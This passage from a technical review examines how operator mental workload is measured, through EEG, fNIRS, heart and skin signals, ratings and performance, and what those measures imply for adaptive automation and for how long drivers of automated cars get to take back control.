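Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce together. Software splits the recording into frequency bands and calculates the power, or strength, of each. As load rises, theta power (about 4 to 7 cycles a second) tends to increase at the front of the head, and alpha power (about 8 to 12) tends to decrease further back. Some researchers combine them:

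workload index = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power

If theta goes from 6 to 9 units and alpha from 12 to 9, the index doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Both 2025 reviews found this pattern in several studies. Diarra and colleagues describe a realistic simulation in which air traffic controllers' index rose with the workload and closely matched their own ratings, though the system may need frequent recalibration. In a study of assembly with a robot, the index peaked during the most demanding steps, but only two people took part.

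The evidence is less consistent when researchers use other ratios. The robot-collaboration review describes studies in which theta divided by alpha rose with workload, and others in which alpha divided by theta rose during demanding assembly work. These ratios are inverses, so if both are measured at the same places on the head, one must fall when the other rises. Different electrode positions might explain the conflict, but if they don't, at least one of the interpretations is wrong.

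Movement can also distort the recordings. When a driver turns her head to check her blind spot, the electrodes pick up electrical signals from her neck muscles and may shift slightly. These errors may not cancel out, because drivers check their blind spots more often in heavy traffic, when their workload is also higher. A careless analyst could mistake one for the other.

EEG can also show how strongly the brain responds to a particular event. Researchers average the recordings from many similar events so that unrelated activity cancels out. Lohani and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers who were talking on a mobile phone had a weaker brain response to the brake lights of the car ahead. The method resembles a secondary task, but the driver doesn't have to press anything. A similar study in the robot-collaboration review found that people's brains responded less to a robot's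 errors when their workload was higher. This is close to what a safety engineer wants to know, but a good robot would make too few errors to produce a reliable average.

These responses also weaken with fatigue and declining vigilance, so they can't distinguish underload from overload. Alpha power is more promising because it tends to rise with drowsiness and fall with mental effort. Some researchers argue that the rise reflects withdrawn attention or a monotonous view, not fatigue. Withdrawn attention would be just as important to detect in someone supervising automation, but a rise caused only by a monotonous view would be a false alarm.

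### Blood flow in the brain

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines near-infrared light through the scalp and measures how much comes back. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the light differently from oxygen-poor blood. When part of the brain becomes more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there. The sensors usually sit on the forehead because it has no hair to block the light and the brain area behind it is involved in working memory and planning.

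Head movement disturbs fNIRS less than it disturbs EEG, and fNIRS locates brain activity more precisely. But fNIRS relies on changes in blood flow, which take several seconds. If a driver has seven seconds to take over from the automation, the emergency may be nearly over before the signal changes.

Oxygen levels rose with harder tasks in studies of drivers, office workers and air traffic controllers. Practice can reduce them, so if an operator tries the old interface first, the new one may look easier just because she has had more training. The robot-collaboration review cites a study in which people had lower levels when working with a robot than when working alone or with another person, which was interpreted as a sign that the robot had reduced their workload.

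Activity at the front of the brain, measured with fNIRS, fell when people used adaptive cruise control in a simulator, and it was lower when they monitored an automated car than when they drove. The lower activity could be a sign that people were less engaged, which makes fNIRS a plausible measure of underload. However, a low reading doesn't show whether the operator is comfortable or has stopped paying attention.

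The fNIRS signal is harder to interpret at high workload. In one study of air traffic control, it levelled off while the controllers' workload ratings kept rising. Diarra and colleagues also cite work in which brain activity fell once people were overloaded. When that happens, the same reading can come from a manageable load or an overload, as with pupil size.

### Baselines and differences between people

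People differ so much that a raw value reveals little about workload. In the simulator experiment by Bend and colleagues, consistent differences between drivers accounted for about 90% of the variation in blink rate that remained after allowing for the difficulty of the road. Age, caffeine, medication and lack of sleep each affect at least one of the signals. A fixed limit, such as "fewer than eight blinks a minute means overload", would mostly pick out people who rarely blink.

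The usual remedy is to compare people with themselves, and many researchers do this by recording a few minutes of rest and subtracting the result. This works only if the person is actually resting. For example, a newcomer's heart rate might be 85 beats per minute while she waits nervously to work with a robot and 88 once she starts, while an experienced colleague's goes from 65 to 75. The newcomer's smaller increase could make her job look easier, although she may be struggling more. Pupil measurements also require the same lighting during rest and work. Bend and colleagues had no such baseline, so they left pupil size out of their main analysis.

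Another method is to convert each person's values to z-scores, as Chen and colleagues did:

z = (value − the person's average) ÷ the person's standard deviation

If one operator's skin conductance is 2, 3 and 4 microsiemens in three tasks and another's is 10, 12 and 14, both get scores of −1, 0 and 1. The researcher can see that both reacted most to the third task. But the scores don't show how large the reactions were, and each operator will have a "high" score on some task even if all three were easy.

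Z-scores can mislead in the same way at the low end, because an operator who was underloaded all day will still have an average z-score of zero. A resting baseline doesn't solve this either. A supervisor's heart rate may be lower at five in the morning than it was at rest at the start of her shift, simply because of the hour. A better comparison for underload would be the same person doing the same job at a moderate pace, at a similar time of day and the same room temperature.

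## When measures disagree, and estimating workload live

Comparing an operator with herself removes some misleading differences between people, but measures of the same work can still conflict. Odoh, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*, had 35 people guide a ring along a wire with a remotely controlled robot arm while doing a spoken memory task. When the memory task got harder, people rated their mental workload higher, but their errors (touching the wire) didn't increase significantly and their pulse rate hardly changed.

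### One quantity or several

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. It is often low for workload measures.

*The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports a test with 150 people and a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. In four scenarios, people watched for threats, for changes, or for both at once. The researchers recorded brain waves, heart rhythm, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and eye movements, and collected workload ratings. Several measures responded to the differences between scenarios, and each was reliable. Yet the ratings and the bodily measures were largely independent. A factor analysis, which looks for a common source behind measures that rise and fall together, found no general workload factor. An earlier conference paper, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive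 But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014), had found several factors, each tied to a single response system.

Ratings don't track performance closely either. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews and colleagues list ten correlations between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks. Only four show the expected pattern, in which people who report more workload do significantly worse. In a simulated drive with 173 people, the correlations with lane keeping and with reaction time to hazards were 0.00 and 0.02.

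These results could mean that workload is a single hidden quantity that every measure captures badly. They could also mean that "workload" is a label for several different responses, such as a feeling of strain, a faster heartbeat and slower reactions to a buzzer, which hard work often but not always triggers together.

Random measurement error can't rescue the single-quantity reading by itself. Error weakens correlations in a predictable way:

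observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Suppose two measures each have a reliability of 0.8, where 1 means no random error. If they measured the same quantity and differed only through random error, they would correlate at 0.8. Random error alone would lower the correlation to 0.2 only if their reliabilities averaged about 0.2, which is too low to call them reliable. However, reliability only means that a measure is consistent, and a skin sensor that responds mostly to room temperature can be very consistent. Reliable measures could therefore reflect the same quantity and still correlate weakly, because heat, light and movement also affect them.

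Differences between people can also hide agreement between measures. Suppose one operator's pulse goes from 60 to 66 on a harder task and her workload rating from 60 to 75, while a colleague's pulse goes from 80 to 86 and his rating from 30 to 45. Both measures rise in both people, but when the two are compared on the same task, the one with the faster pulse reports less workload. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for agreement may be stronger within individuals. In the 2015 study, the changes in heart rate variability and brain oxygen from low to high workload did suggest a shared factor, which the researchers called effort. This is some support for a common quantity, but it covers only two of the many measures.

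Whether workload is one quantity or several separate responses affects what an engineer should do with conflicting results. Suppose a new control panel lowers workload ratings but makes operators slower to respond to a buzzer. If workload is one quantity, one of the measures is probably wrong, and averaging several should cancel some of the errors. If it is several responses, both results can be right, because the panel can feel easier to use while leaving operators less spare capacity. An average would hide that difference, so the engineer should instead choose the measure that best predicts the failure she wants to prevent, such as a missed pedestrian.

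Matthews and colleagues call this practical approach operationalism: a NASA-TLX score is just the result of filling in the form, and is worth collecting if it predicts something useful. They also suggest a more ambitious alternative, that ratings reflect how people judge themselves. An employee may prefer to report a moderate workload because a low one suggests idleness and a high one suggests exploitation. That would explain why ratings can be informative about an operator's behaviour even when they don't match her pulse.

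It is safer to treat workload measures as tracking several responses rather than a single quantity. Engineers can do this without proving that no single quantity exists, and they will at least notice when a design improves one response and worsens another.

### The teleoperation comparison

Odoh and colleagues collected all three kinds of measure during the same task. People moved one robot arm by hand, and an identical arm behind a curtain copied the movement. They watched the hidden arm through two cameras and had a minute to move a ring back and forth along a straight 75-centimetre wire without touching the wire.

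Meanwhile they did an *n*-back task, with a digit every three seconds and levels from 0-back to 3-back. They answered each digit aloud with "yes" or "no", and at 0-back they just said "yes" every time, so that speaking would not differ much between levels. Each person did every level three times with the robot and three times standing still, and rated the workload from 1 to 5 after each minute. The results with the robot were:

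| Measure | Change as the memory task got harder |
|---|---|
| Rated mental workload | Rose at every level |
| Ring touches and contact time | No significant change |
| Average arm speed | Fell from 3.6 to 3.0 cm per second between 0-back and 3-back |
| Average arm power | Fell from 1.93 watts at 0-back to 1.59 at 2-back and 1.45 at 3-back |
| Energy used by the arm | Fell from 64.8 to 48.0 joules between 0-back and 3-back |
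| Smoothness of movement | No significant change |
| Skin conductance and pulse rate | No significant change |
| Oxygen at the front of the brain | No change that passed the researchers' checks |

Brain oxygen distinguished 2-back and 3-back from 1-back when people stood still, but not when they operated the robot. Skin conductance and pulse rate were slightly higher with the robot than without it, which could be due to the physical work.

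In the study by Odoh and colleagues, ratings detected changes in demand better than performance or physiology did, separating all four levels. Expectation may explain part of that advantage, because a recorded message announced the level before each trial. Odoh and colleagues conclude that performance was the most robust way to detect changes in demand, but the performance measures mostly separated only the lowest and highest levels. These measures also amount to little more than one finding, because power is torque multiplied by joint speed and so tends to fall when the arm slows down.

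Slowing down may also explain why people didn't make more errors. The ring was 12 centimetres across, leaving almost 6 centimetres on each side of the wire, so the task may also have required too little precision for errors to increase.

The evidence against the bodily measures is convincing only for pulse rate. If pulse rates had a standard deviation of 12 beats a minute, the published statistics imply that the averages for the four levels were within about a quarter of a beat of each other. But the measure labelled pulse rate variability is the average time between beats, not the variation in it, so the study didn't test heart rate variability. The published formula for skin conductance subtracts each trial's average from the same trial and then averages the result, which always gives zero, so the researchers must have calculated something else, and it's unclear what.

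The analysis of arm speed treats 420 one-minute trials as independent, although they came from 35 people who did 12 each. The difference in speed was only just significant (p = 0.044), and accounting for the repeated trials could strengthen or weaken the evidence for it.

How far the result generalises depends mostly on whether operators are free to slow down. The participants were mainly students and staff with little experience, doing a repetitive task at their own pace. A remote driver merging into traffic can't always slow down, so overload might show up as errors instead. Speed is also hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the task, because an operator who slows down next to a fragile pipe may just be careful. Someone who supervises robots or advises vehicles doesn't control an arm whose speed could be measured. The study supports recording what the machine does, which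 often requires nothing extra, but it gives little reason to abandon body sensors in other jobs.

### How a live estimator works

A live estimator is a program that uses recent signals to guess an operator's workload while she works. If workload consists of several responses, one signal is unlikely to be enough. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Workload Is Multidimensional, Not Unitary*, call for algorithms that combine several measures and allow for differences in how people respond.

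Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, built an estimator for professional helicopter pilots in a highly realistic simulator. Nine pilots flew an easier reconnaissance mission and a harder rescue mission, and seven of them provided usable data. The researchers had to make five choices:

1. **Signals.** They recorded heart rate, breathing and gaze, the movements of the helicopter, and the pilot's use of the controls.
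2. **Time windows.** They cut out 50 seconds around each moment of interest, from 40 seconds before it to 10 seconds after. A shorter window contains fewer heartbeats and glances, while a longer one can mix a calm spell with a busy one.
3. **Features.** They reduced each window to 76 numbers, such as average heart rate and how much the force on the pedals varied.
4. **Labels.** At key moments the pilots rated their workload aloud from 0 to 100. The researchers labelled a moment "high" if the rating was above a personal threshold, which they set so that three-quarters of the pilot's ratings on the easier mission fell below it.
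5. **Classifier.** They trained a program to predict the label from the features. It combines many simple classifiers, each of which looks at a single feature.

The program's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen high-workload moment above a randomly chosen low-workload one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The program reached 0.84 with the full set of features. With bodily signals alone it reached 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the helicopter's movements and 0.76 for the controls.

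This agrees with the teleoperation result, but the program may have learned to recognise difficult flying instead of a busy pilot, since landing on a ship in bad weather takes a lot of pedal work whoever is flying. Roques and colleagues also suggest that its accuracy fell during tasks that didn't show up in the flight data. The program might therefore underestimate the workload of a pilot having a difficult radio conversation in level flight.

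### What the labels allow it to learn

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so it can't be much better than they are. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a classifier that always identified the true workload would agree with them only 85% of the time. Systematic errors are worse, because the classifier can learn them and score higher by doing so.

Das and colleagues found that 41 of 75 recent studies took their workload labels from task difficulty, performance or similar criteria, and 21 took them from operators' own ratings. With difficulty labels, a program's estimate of "high" counts as correct whenever the task is classed as hard, even when the operator is an expert who finds it easy. Operators' ratings avoid that problem, but a single rating for a ten-minute task gives every moment in it the same label.

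To test how much the choice of label matters, Roques and colleagues retrained their program with the pilots' NASA-TLX scores as labels, and the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.73. With scores predicted by two flight experts, it fell to 0.62. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the questionnaires covered only the harder mission and used windows of different lengths. The label with the highest AUC is not necessarily the best, since a label can be easy to predict without being close to the truth. The dispute about what workload is matters in practice because an engineer has to decide which response counts as workload before she can train a program to estimate it.

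### Testing on familiar people

An estimator also looks more accurate when it is tested on people whose data it was trained on. It can learn that one operator's pulse is 62 when she is relaxed and 70 when she is busy, and that a colleague's is 80 and 88. Neither pattern helps it judge whether a newcomer with a pulse of 74 is busy. If researchers divide windows between training and testing at random, the test may even include windows recorded a few seconds after ones used for training.

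Among the studies that Das and colleagues reviewed, average accuracy was 85.6% when estimators were tested on people included in their training data and 80.3% when they were tested on new people. Accuracy exceeded 90% in 38% of the studies that tested familiar people and 8% of those that tested new people. The two averages come from different sets of studies with different tasks, so the 5.3-point difference is only a rough guide to how much accuracy an individual estimator would lose on new people. Roques and colleagues trained and tested their program on the same seven pilots, so their AUC of 0.84 doesn't show how well it would work on a new pilot.

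A new task can reduce a workload estimator's accuracy more than a new person does. Das and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which accuracy was 95.3% within one level of difficulty, 72.2% across levels and 53.8% across tasks. An estimator tested on one kind of vehicle request could therefore fail when the requests change.

### Remote assistance and a camera

In *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance*, Walocha and colleagues (2025) had 37 people with technical qualifications, aged 22 to 31, help simulated driverless vehicles from a desk with seven screens. Participants handled three kinds of request with no extra task, with a spoken 1-back task and with a 2-back task. The extra load made them perform worse, and their skin conductance and pupil size differed clearly between the conditions. A classifier tested on people whose data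 had been left out of its training identified the condition correctly 58% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The signals contain some information about a stranger's workload, but the estimator is right only 58% of the time, and even that may be optimistic. The researchers chose the features with data from everyone, including the people they later tested on. They also converted each person's signals to z-scores, so a new assistant would have to do some easy and some hard work before the estimator could classify her workload. The labels were levels of a memory task that real assistants don't do.

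Skin conductance separated the memory levels in this study but not in the teleoperation one. Speech may partly explain the difference. People answered the memory task aloud, so they also talked less in the condition without it, whereas everyone in the teleoperation study spoke at every level. Moving a robot arm also disturbs a sensor on the hand more than sitting at a desk does. The two studies suggest that engineers should test body sensors in the job where they want to use them.

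Some workload estimators need no sensors on the body. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, used one colour-and-depth camera to watch people assemble a gearbox with a robot. The program uses head direction and hand position to estimate whether the worker is attending to the parts, the instructions, the assembly or the robot. It also counts switches between these areas and measures hesitation, the share of time working with the robot when the worker's hand is almost still. The overall score is a weighted sum of five such indicators.

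The separate indicators can help an engineer find the source of a problem, such as unclear instructions. But a worker who sensibly waits for a slow robot gets the same hesitation score as one who is confused. The evidence is also thin. Ten people took part, and their workload ratings rose with the difficulty of the assembly. The camera's score was significantly associated with heart measures in seven of the nine people with complete data, but the paper gives only p values, not the direction or strength of the associations. One p value is negative, which is impossible. Xiong and colleagues describe the score as a stand-in based on behaviour, not a direct measure of workload.

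### From estimate to action

Adaptive automation uses estimates like these to adjust a person's work. When a remote assistant's estimated workload rises, the system could hide map layers she doesn't need, hold back a routine message, or send the next vehicle to a colleague. In a car, it could give the driver more time to take over. The right action depends on what happens if the estimate is wrong. If the system overestimates an assistant's workload, hiding a street name does little harm, but delaying a warning about a blocked junction might do more.

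Few researchers have tested the whole loop. Of the 75 studies that Das and colleagues reviewed, 64 only proposed an adaptive system and seven tried one with people. They describe three of these:

- Eight licensed pilots flew in a virtual-reality cockpit that gave them visual, spoken and written cues based on oxygen levels in the brain. They spent more time at what the researchers considered the optimal workload and completed tasks better than without adaptation.
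- A system that used brain waves to reallocate drivers' tasks kept their workload near a moderate level, but performance improved only modestly.
- In a driving simulator, 24 people used steering assistance that changed its strength according to their gaze and steering. They reported lower workload and kept their lane better than with assistance that didn't adapt.

These results show that the loop can work in a simulator. It's harder to tell whether timing the help by estimated workload made a difference, because the extra cues or assistance might have helped at any time. A fairer comparison would give another group the same amount of help at moments unrelated to their workload. Success should also be measured separately from the signal that triggers the help. If brain oxygen is used for both, the system could improve the signal without improving the flying.

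Most of this work is about overload, but a system can also respond when operators have too little to do. *Development of an assistant system for regulating the mental strain state* (Metzger, 2026) describes an assistant for operators of highly automated combine harvesters, who alternate between too little and too much to do. The assistant uses eye and heart signals, among others, and recommends tasks by voice or touchscreen. In a simulated cabin, the recommendations influenced operators' mental strain. A field study on a real harvester found the system practical, but its integration and operators' acceptance of it could be improved. Recommending tasks is a cautious form of adaptation because operators who feel fine can ignore the recommendations.

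Xiong and colleagues describe work by Manzardo and colleagues in which a factory robot changes its speed and path according to the worker's gaze and pupil size. A bright lamp could therefore change the robot's behaviour by narrowing the worker's pupils.

### What can go wrong

Das and colleagues list false alarms among the safety risks that hold these systems back. Even a fairly accurate estimator produces many false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose an assistant is overloaded for ten minutes of an eight-hour shift, and an estimator checks her once a minute. It catches 80% of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 20% of the others. It therefore raises eight correct alarms and 94 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 is real. If each alarm sends a vehicle to a colleague, the colleague gets 94 unnecessary requests and may become overloaded herself.

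The system can also oscillate between displays. Suppose it simplifies the display whenever estimated workload exceeds 70. An assistant whose workload is 75 gets the simple display and her workload drops to 55, so the system restores the full display and her workload returns to 75. With a 50-second window, her screen could change about once a minute. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, such as simplifying above 70 and restoring only below 45, but she may then keep the simple display long after she could use the missing information.

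A related problem affects estimators that rely on performance. If a robot arm's low speed triggers automatic help and the help then moves the arm, the arm's speed no longer reflects the operator's performance. The estimator may wrongly indicate that she has recovered and withdraw the help while she is still overloaded.

Changes can surprise the operator, and they tend to come when she has the least capacity to deal with them. If a vehicle that an assistant was about to answer is reassigned while she is looking at another camera view, she has to work out whether it went to someone else, solved its own problem or lost its connection. Announcing each change would help, but it would also give a busy person one more message to deal with. It is probably better to make changes between requests and let her reverse them.

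Finally, a system that estimates workload all day has to monitor the worker continuously. Heart and eye signals can reveal tiredness or stress, and an employer could use them to rank staff or decide whose contract to renew. Roques and colleagues call recording physiological data ethically problematic and suggest that machine data could reduce the need for it. But an employer could also rank workers using logs of their control movements, and a camera still films them even if they wear no sensors. Monitoring may also change the measurements. Some assistants may work more slowly if they learn that a high estimate brings fewer vehicles, or hide that they are struggling if it leads to a meeting with a manager. An employer could reduce both problems by using the estimate only to adjust the display and deleting it at the end of the shift, but engineers would then lose the data they need to check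 whether the system works.

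## The driver who must take back control

A car that can estimate its driver's workload could use the estimate to decide how early to request a takeover. Whether a few extra seconds would help depends on what the driver has to do in that time.

### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a driver is answering a message while her Level 3 car follows the right-hand lane of a motorway. A broken-down van blocks the lane ahead, and the car asks her to take over. She has to:

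1. notice the request
2. drop the other task, which may mean finding somewhere to put her phone
3. look at the road
4. rebuild her picture of the traffic, including the cars behind her and in the next lane
5. decide whether to brake, change lanes or do both
6. act
7. stabilise the car, so that it holds its lane and speed again.

These steps overlap. She can put her hands on the wheel while still looking at the phone, and she may start to brake before she knows whether the next lane is free.

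Some drivers miss the warning to take back control. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, 29 people in a simulator typed city names or searched for shapes on a tablet until a takeover warning appeared, either in their line of sight on the windscreen or on a second tablet beside the steering wheel. They missed 3 warnings on the windscreen and 15 on the second tablet. When they responded, they were on average 0.19 seconds slower with the tablet warnings. When the researchers counted each miss as 7 seconds, the full time available, the difference grew to 0.62 seconds. Leaving misses out of the average can therefore make a badly placed warning look almost as good as a well-placed one.

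### Takeover time, time budget and takeover quality

Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving. Researchers disagree about when manual driving starts, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example with her hands on the wheel. The review uses the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

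The time budget runs from the request to the moment the automation can no longer cope. In many experiments, that is when the car would hit an obstacle if it kept its speed and lane. The takeover buffer is the part of the budget left after the takeover time, during which the driver has to brake or steer clear.

Takeover quality means how safely and smoothly the driver handles the situation. The review lists 38 measures of how takeovers turn out, none of them an accepted standard. The measures can also conflict. A driver who brakes very hard may score well for keeping a long minimum time to collision but poorly for high peak braking.

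A driver can take the controls quickly and still make a poor decision. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because reaching for the controls is close to a reflex. Suppose one driver grabs the wheel after one second and swerves left without checking her mirror. Another takes three seconds, sees a car alongside and brakes behind the van ahead. The first driver has the better takeover time. If the next lane happens to be empty, she also avoids a crash, and the driving data won't show that she didn't check her mirror.

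A long takeover time can be the driver's choice. The second experiment in *Your Interface, Your Control* had 37 participants. The car counted down from 4, 8 or 12 seconds before it stopped driving itself, and there was no hazard ahead. Some participants waited until the countdown ended.

### Seven seconds at 100 km/h

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so a request 7 seconds before an obstacle comes 194 metres away from it. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes and that she reaches the necessary braking at once:

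| Takeover time | Distance covered | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 42 m | 153 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.7 s | 75 m | 119 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | 117 m | 78 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 153 m | 42 m | 9.3 m/s² |

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of international rules for assisted driving, treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. A driver who takes 4.2 seconds has used 60% of her available time and, by that standard, is already in an emergency. At 5.5 seconds, she would need to brake about as hard as a car can on a dry road. Changing lanes may take less distance than stopping, but she needs time to check that the lane is free.

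### How long should the budget be?

According to Liang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 520 cases from the literature and found mean takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Many of the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how fast someone reading a book would respond.

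An average is also the wrong basis for a time budget, because a minority of drivers take much longer. In one study in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would have 0.8 seconds left of a 7-second budget. However, the situation in that study was not urgent, and such a driver might have hurried if it had been.

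Drivers also tend to take longer to take over when they have more time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, the average takeover time was 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second one. The two extra seconds therefore left drivers with only 1.2 more seconds after the takeover. They may have used the other 0.8 seconds to look around.

Drivers in experiments commonly get 7 seconds to take back control, and Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10. In the 11 studies the review tabulates, the recommended time ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. Speed explains part of this range. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

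In eight of the 11 studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, the only one they had tested, or a longer one. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not whether 10 would be better still. Liang and colleagues use the recommendations to calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds and suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time, but these estimates partly reflect which budgets researchers chose to test.

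The review proposes an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse. Good evidence shows that very short budgets are harmful. The case against long ones is weaker and is mostly about inefficiency and drivers' experience, although drivers might also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. But extra time is useful only if drivers spend it preparing. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers got a first warning to get ready and a second to act. Drivers paid more attention to their other task when the warnings were 9 seconds apart instead of 7.

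### Other tasks and traffic

Traffic can slow a takeover much more than a phone conversation does. The review gives average times from a study by Körber and colleagues, in which younger and older people took over in light, medium and heavy traffic, with and without a phone conversation. Going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.95 seconds, and the conversation added about 0.15. At the study's speed of 120 km/h, a car travels about 32 metres during the delay from traffic and 5 metres during the delay from the conversation.

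The type of warning can affect response time more than the conversation does. In a study by Yoon and colleagues, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning and 1.88 seconds when it came with a vibration.

In the takeover experiment described earlier, at Delft University of Technology, Liang and colleagues had 57 people take over a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Each person took over once in every combination of three traffic levels (0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of the n-back memory task (0-back, 1-back or 2-back). After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and a message told the driver to take over, 7 seconds before the car would hit an obstacle. The driver had to stop the memory task, overtake the obstacle and return to the right-hand lane.

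Nobody crashed. Heavier traffic made all six measures worse, but a harder memory task affected only three:

| Measure | Heavier traffic | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Shorter | Shorter |
| Peak braking | Harder | No significant change |
| Peak steering angle | Larger | No significant change |
| Satisfaction with own performance | Lower | Lower |
| Worry about an accident | Higher | Higher |
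| Feeling of having enough time | Lower | No significant change |

The statistical test treats every takeover as independent, although each driver contributed nine, so the exact p values may be somewhat unreliable. The difference in braking is too large for this to matter much.

The researchers also conclude that a takeover buffer of 5 to 6 seconds is best, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Every budget was 7 seconds, so the buffer was 7 seconds minus the takeover time, and a driver with a 6-second buffer had responded within about a second. Quick takeovers went better, perhaps because those drivers were more skilled or had less traffic around them, but this doesn't show that a slow driver would do better with a longer budget.

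Drivers' own preferences are more direct evidence for more time. After each takeover they said how many seconds they would have liked to add or remove, and the answers fitted a simple line:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took 2 seconds to take back control would want about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who took 5 would want about 10.4. The researchers turned these preferences into a rule for an adaptive time budget. The car predicts the driver's takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. Oddly, this gives a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds a budget of 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, only 8.4.

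The rule came 13% closer to drivers' preferences than the fixed 7 seconds did. But drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed time budget might have come just as close. Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive time budget.

### Does mental load matter?

*When Context Dominates*, a Villanova University study, compared the effects of mental load and hazard type. In a simulated car, 38 drivers each took back control six times. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a stationary vehicle blocking the left lane. Before each takeover request, drivers had no extra task, a conversation or a spoken 2-back task.

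The type of hazard made a large difference. With no extra task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to get clear of the pedestrian, and about 8.6 seconds for the stationary vehicle. Average braking was harder for the pedestrian, at 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1. The 2-back task changed the duration with the pedestrian by only 0.05 seconds. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily a worse one, because a pedestrian who is still walking can delay even an alert driver.

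Drivers in the Delft study came closer to a collision when their memory task was harder, but in the Villanova study the extra tasks had no significant overall effect on the main driving measures. This conflict has several likely explanations.

The Delft team compared a harder version of the memory task with an easier one, while the Villanova team compared the task with no task at all. If watching the automation is itself demanding, or lets attention drift, a 2-back task could be worse than a 0-back task but no worse than having nothing to do.

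The two studies also began measuring at different moments. The Delft study measured minimum time to collision from the takeover request onwards. The Villanova study began measuring at the driver's first input, so a memory task could have delayed that input without affecting the results. The Villanova simulator recorded driving data only once a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

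The Villanova result is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the 2-back task on duration runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, which includes effects large enough to matter on a road.

A driver can stop a memory task, such as the n-back, as soon as she hears a request to take back control. A task that occupies her eyes and hands may take longer to stop, so n-back experiments may underestimate how much typing a message impairs a takeover.

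Part of the Villanova team's evidence that idle monitoring takes effort, mentioned earlier, has other possible explanations. The number of skin-conductance responses fell with the extra tasks, but the number per minute did not change significantly, so the recordings may just have been shorter. The lower workload ratings with an extra task could also reflect contrast, since driving may feel like a relief after a memory task.

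The experiments support giving more weight to traffic and the type of hazard than to mental load when setting a time budget. But the Delft drivers knew a request was coming and waited no more than a minute for it, so their results are weak evidence of how a driver would respond after an hour with nothing to do.

### Watching throughout or waiting for a request

A Level 2 driver must watch throughout the drive, and her main problem is underload. She is responsible for everything the car does but has very little to do, much like the operator in the Tempe crash. She can't count on a request to take over. UNECE warns in the regulation's introduction that these systems may not recognise some conditions, so the driver may have to notice for herself that the car hasn't detected a stopped lorry. UNECE also acknowledges there that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less.

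A Level 3 driver may look away from the road until the car asks her to take over, and her main problem is the sudden jump in mental workload. She can be watching a film and, seconds later, have to deal with a blocked lane. If she doesn't know what the traffic is doing when the request comes, she isn't at fault, because she was allowed to ignore it. The time budget for taking over is meant to give her time to find out.

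The division isn't strict. When a Level 2 system fails, its driver faces the same jump, possibly with no warning. A Level 3 driver can also become too drowsy to respond well. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which tired drivers with 5 seconds to take over braked harder, chose less suitable paths and had a higher crash risk than alert ones.

The two drivers therefore need different help. A longer time budget can help the Level 3 driver, but it doesn't help a Level 2 driver whose car fails to detect the problem. She needs something that keeps her attention on the road during the hours when nothing goes wrong.

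### What driver monitoring misses

Driver-monitoring systems use sensors in the wheel to detect whether the driver is holding it, and a camera to estimate where her head and eyes are pointing. UNECE requires Level 2 systems to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the system has to warn her, and if she doesn't respond or take control, it has to stop the car.

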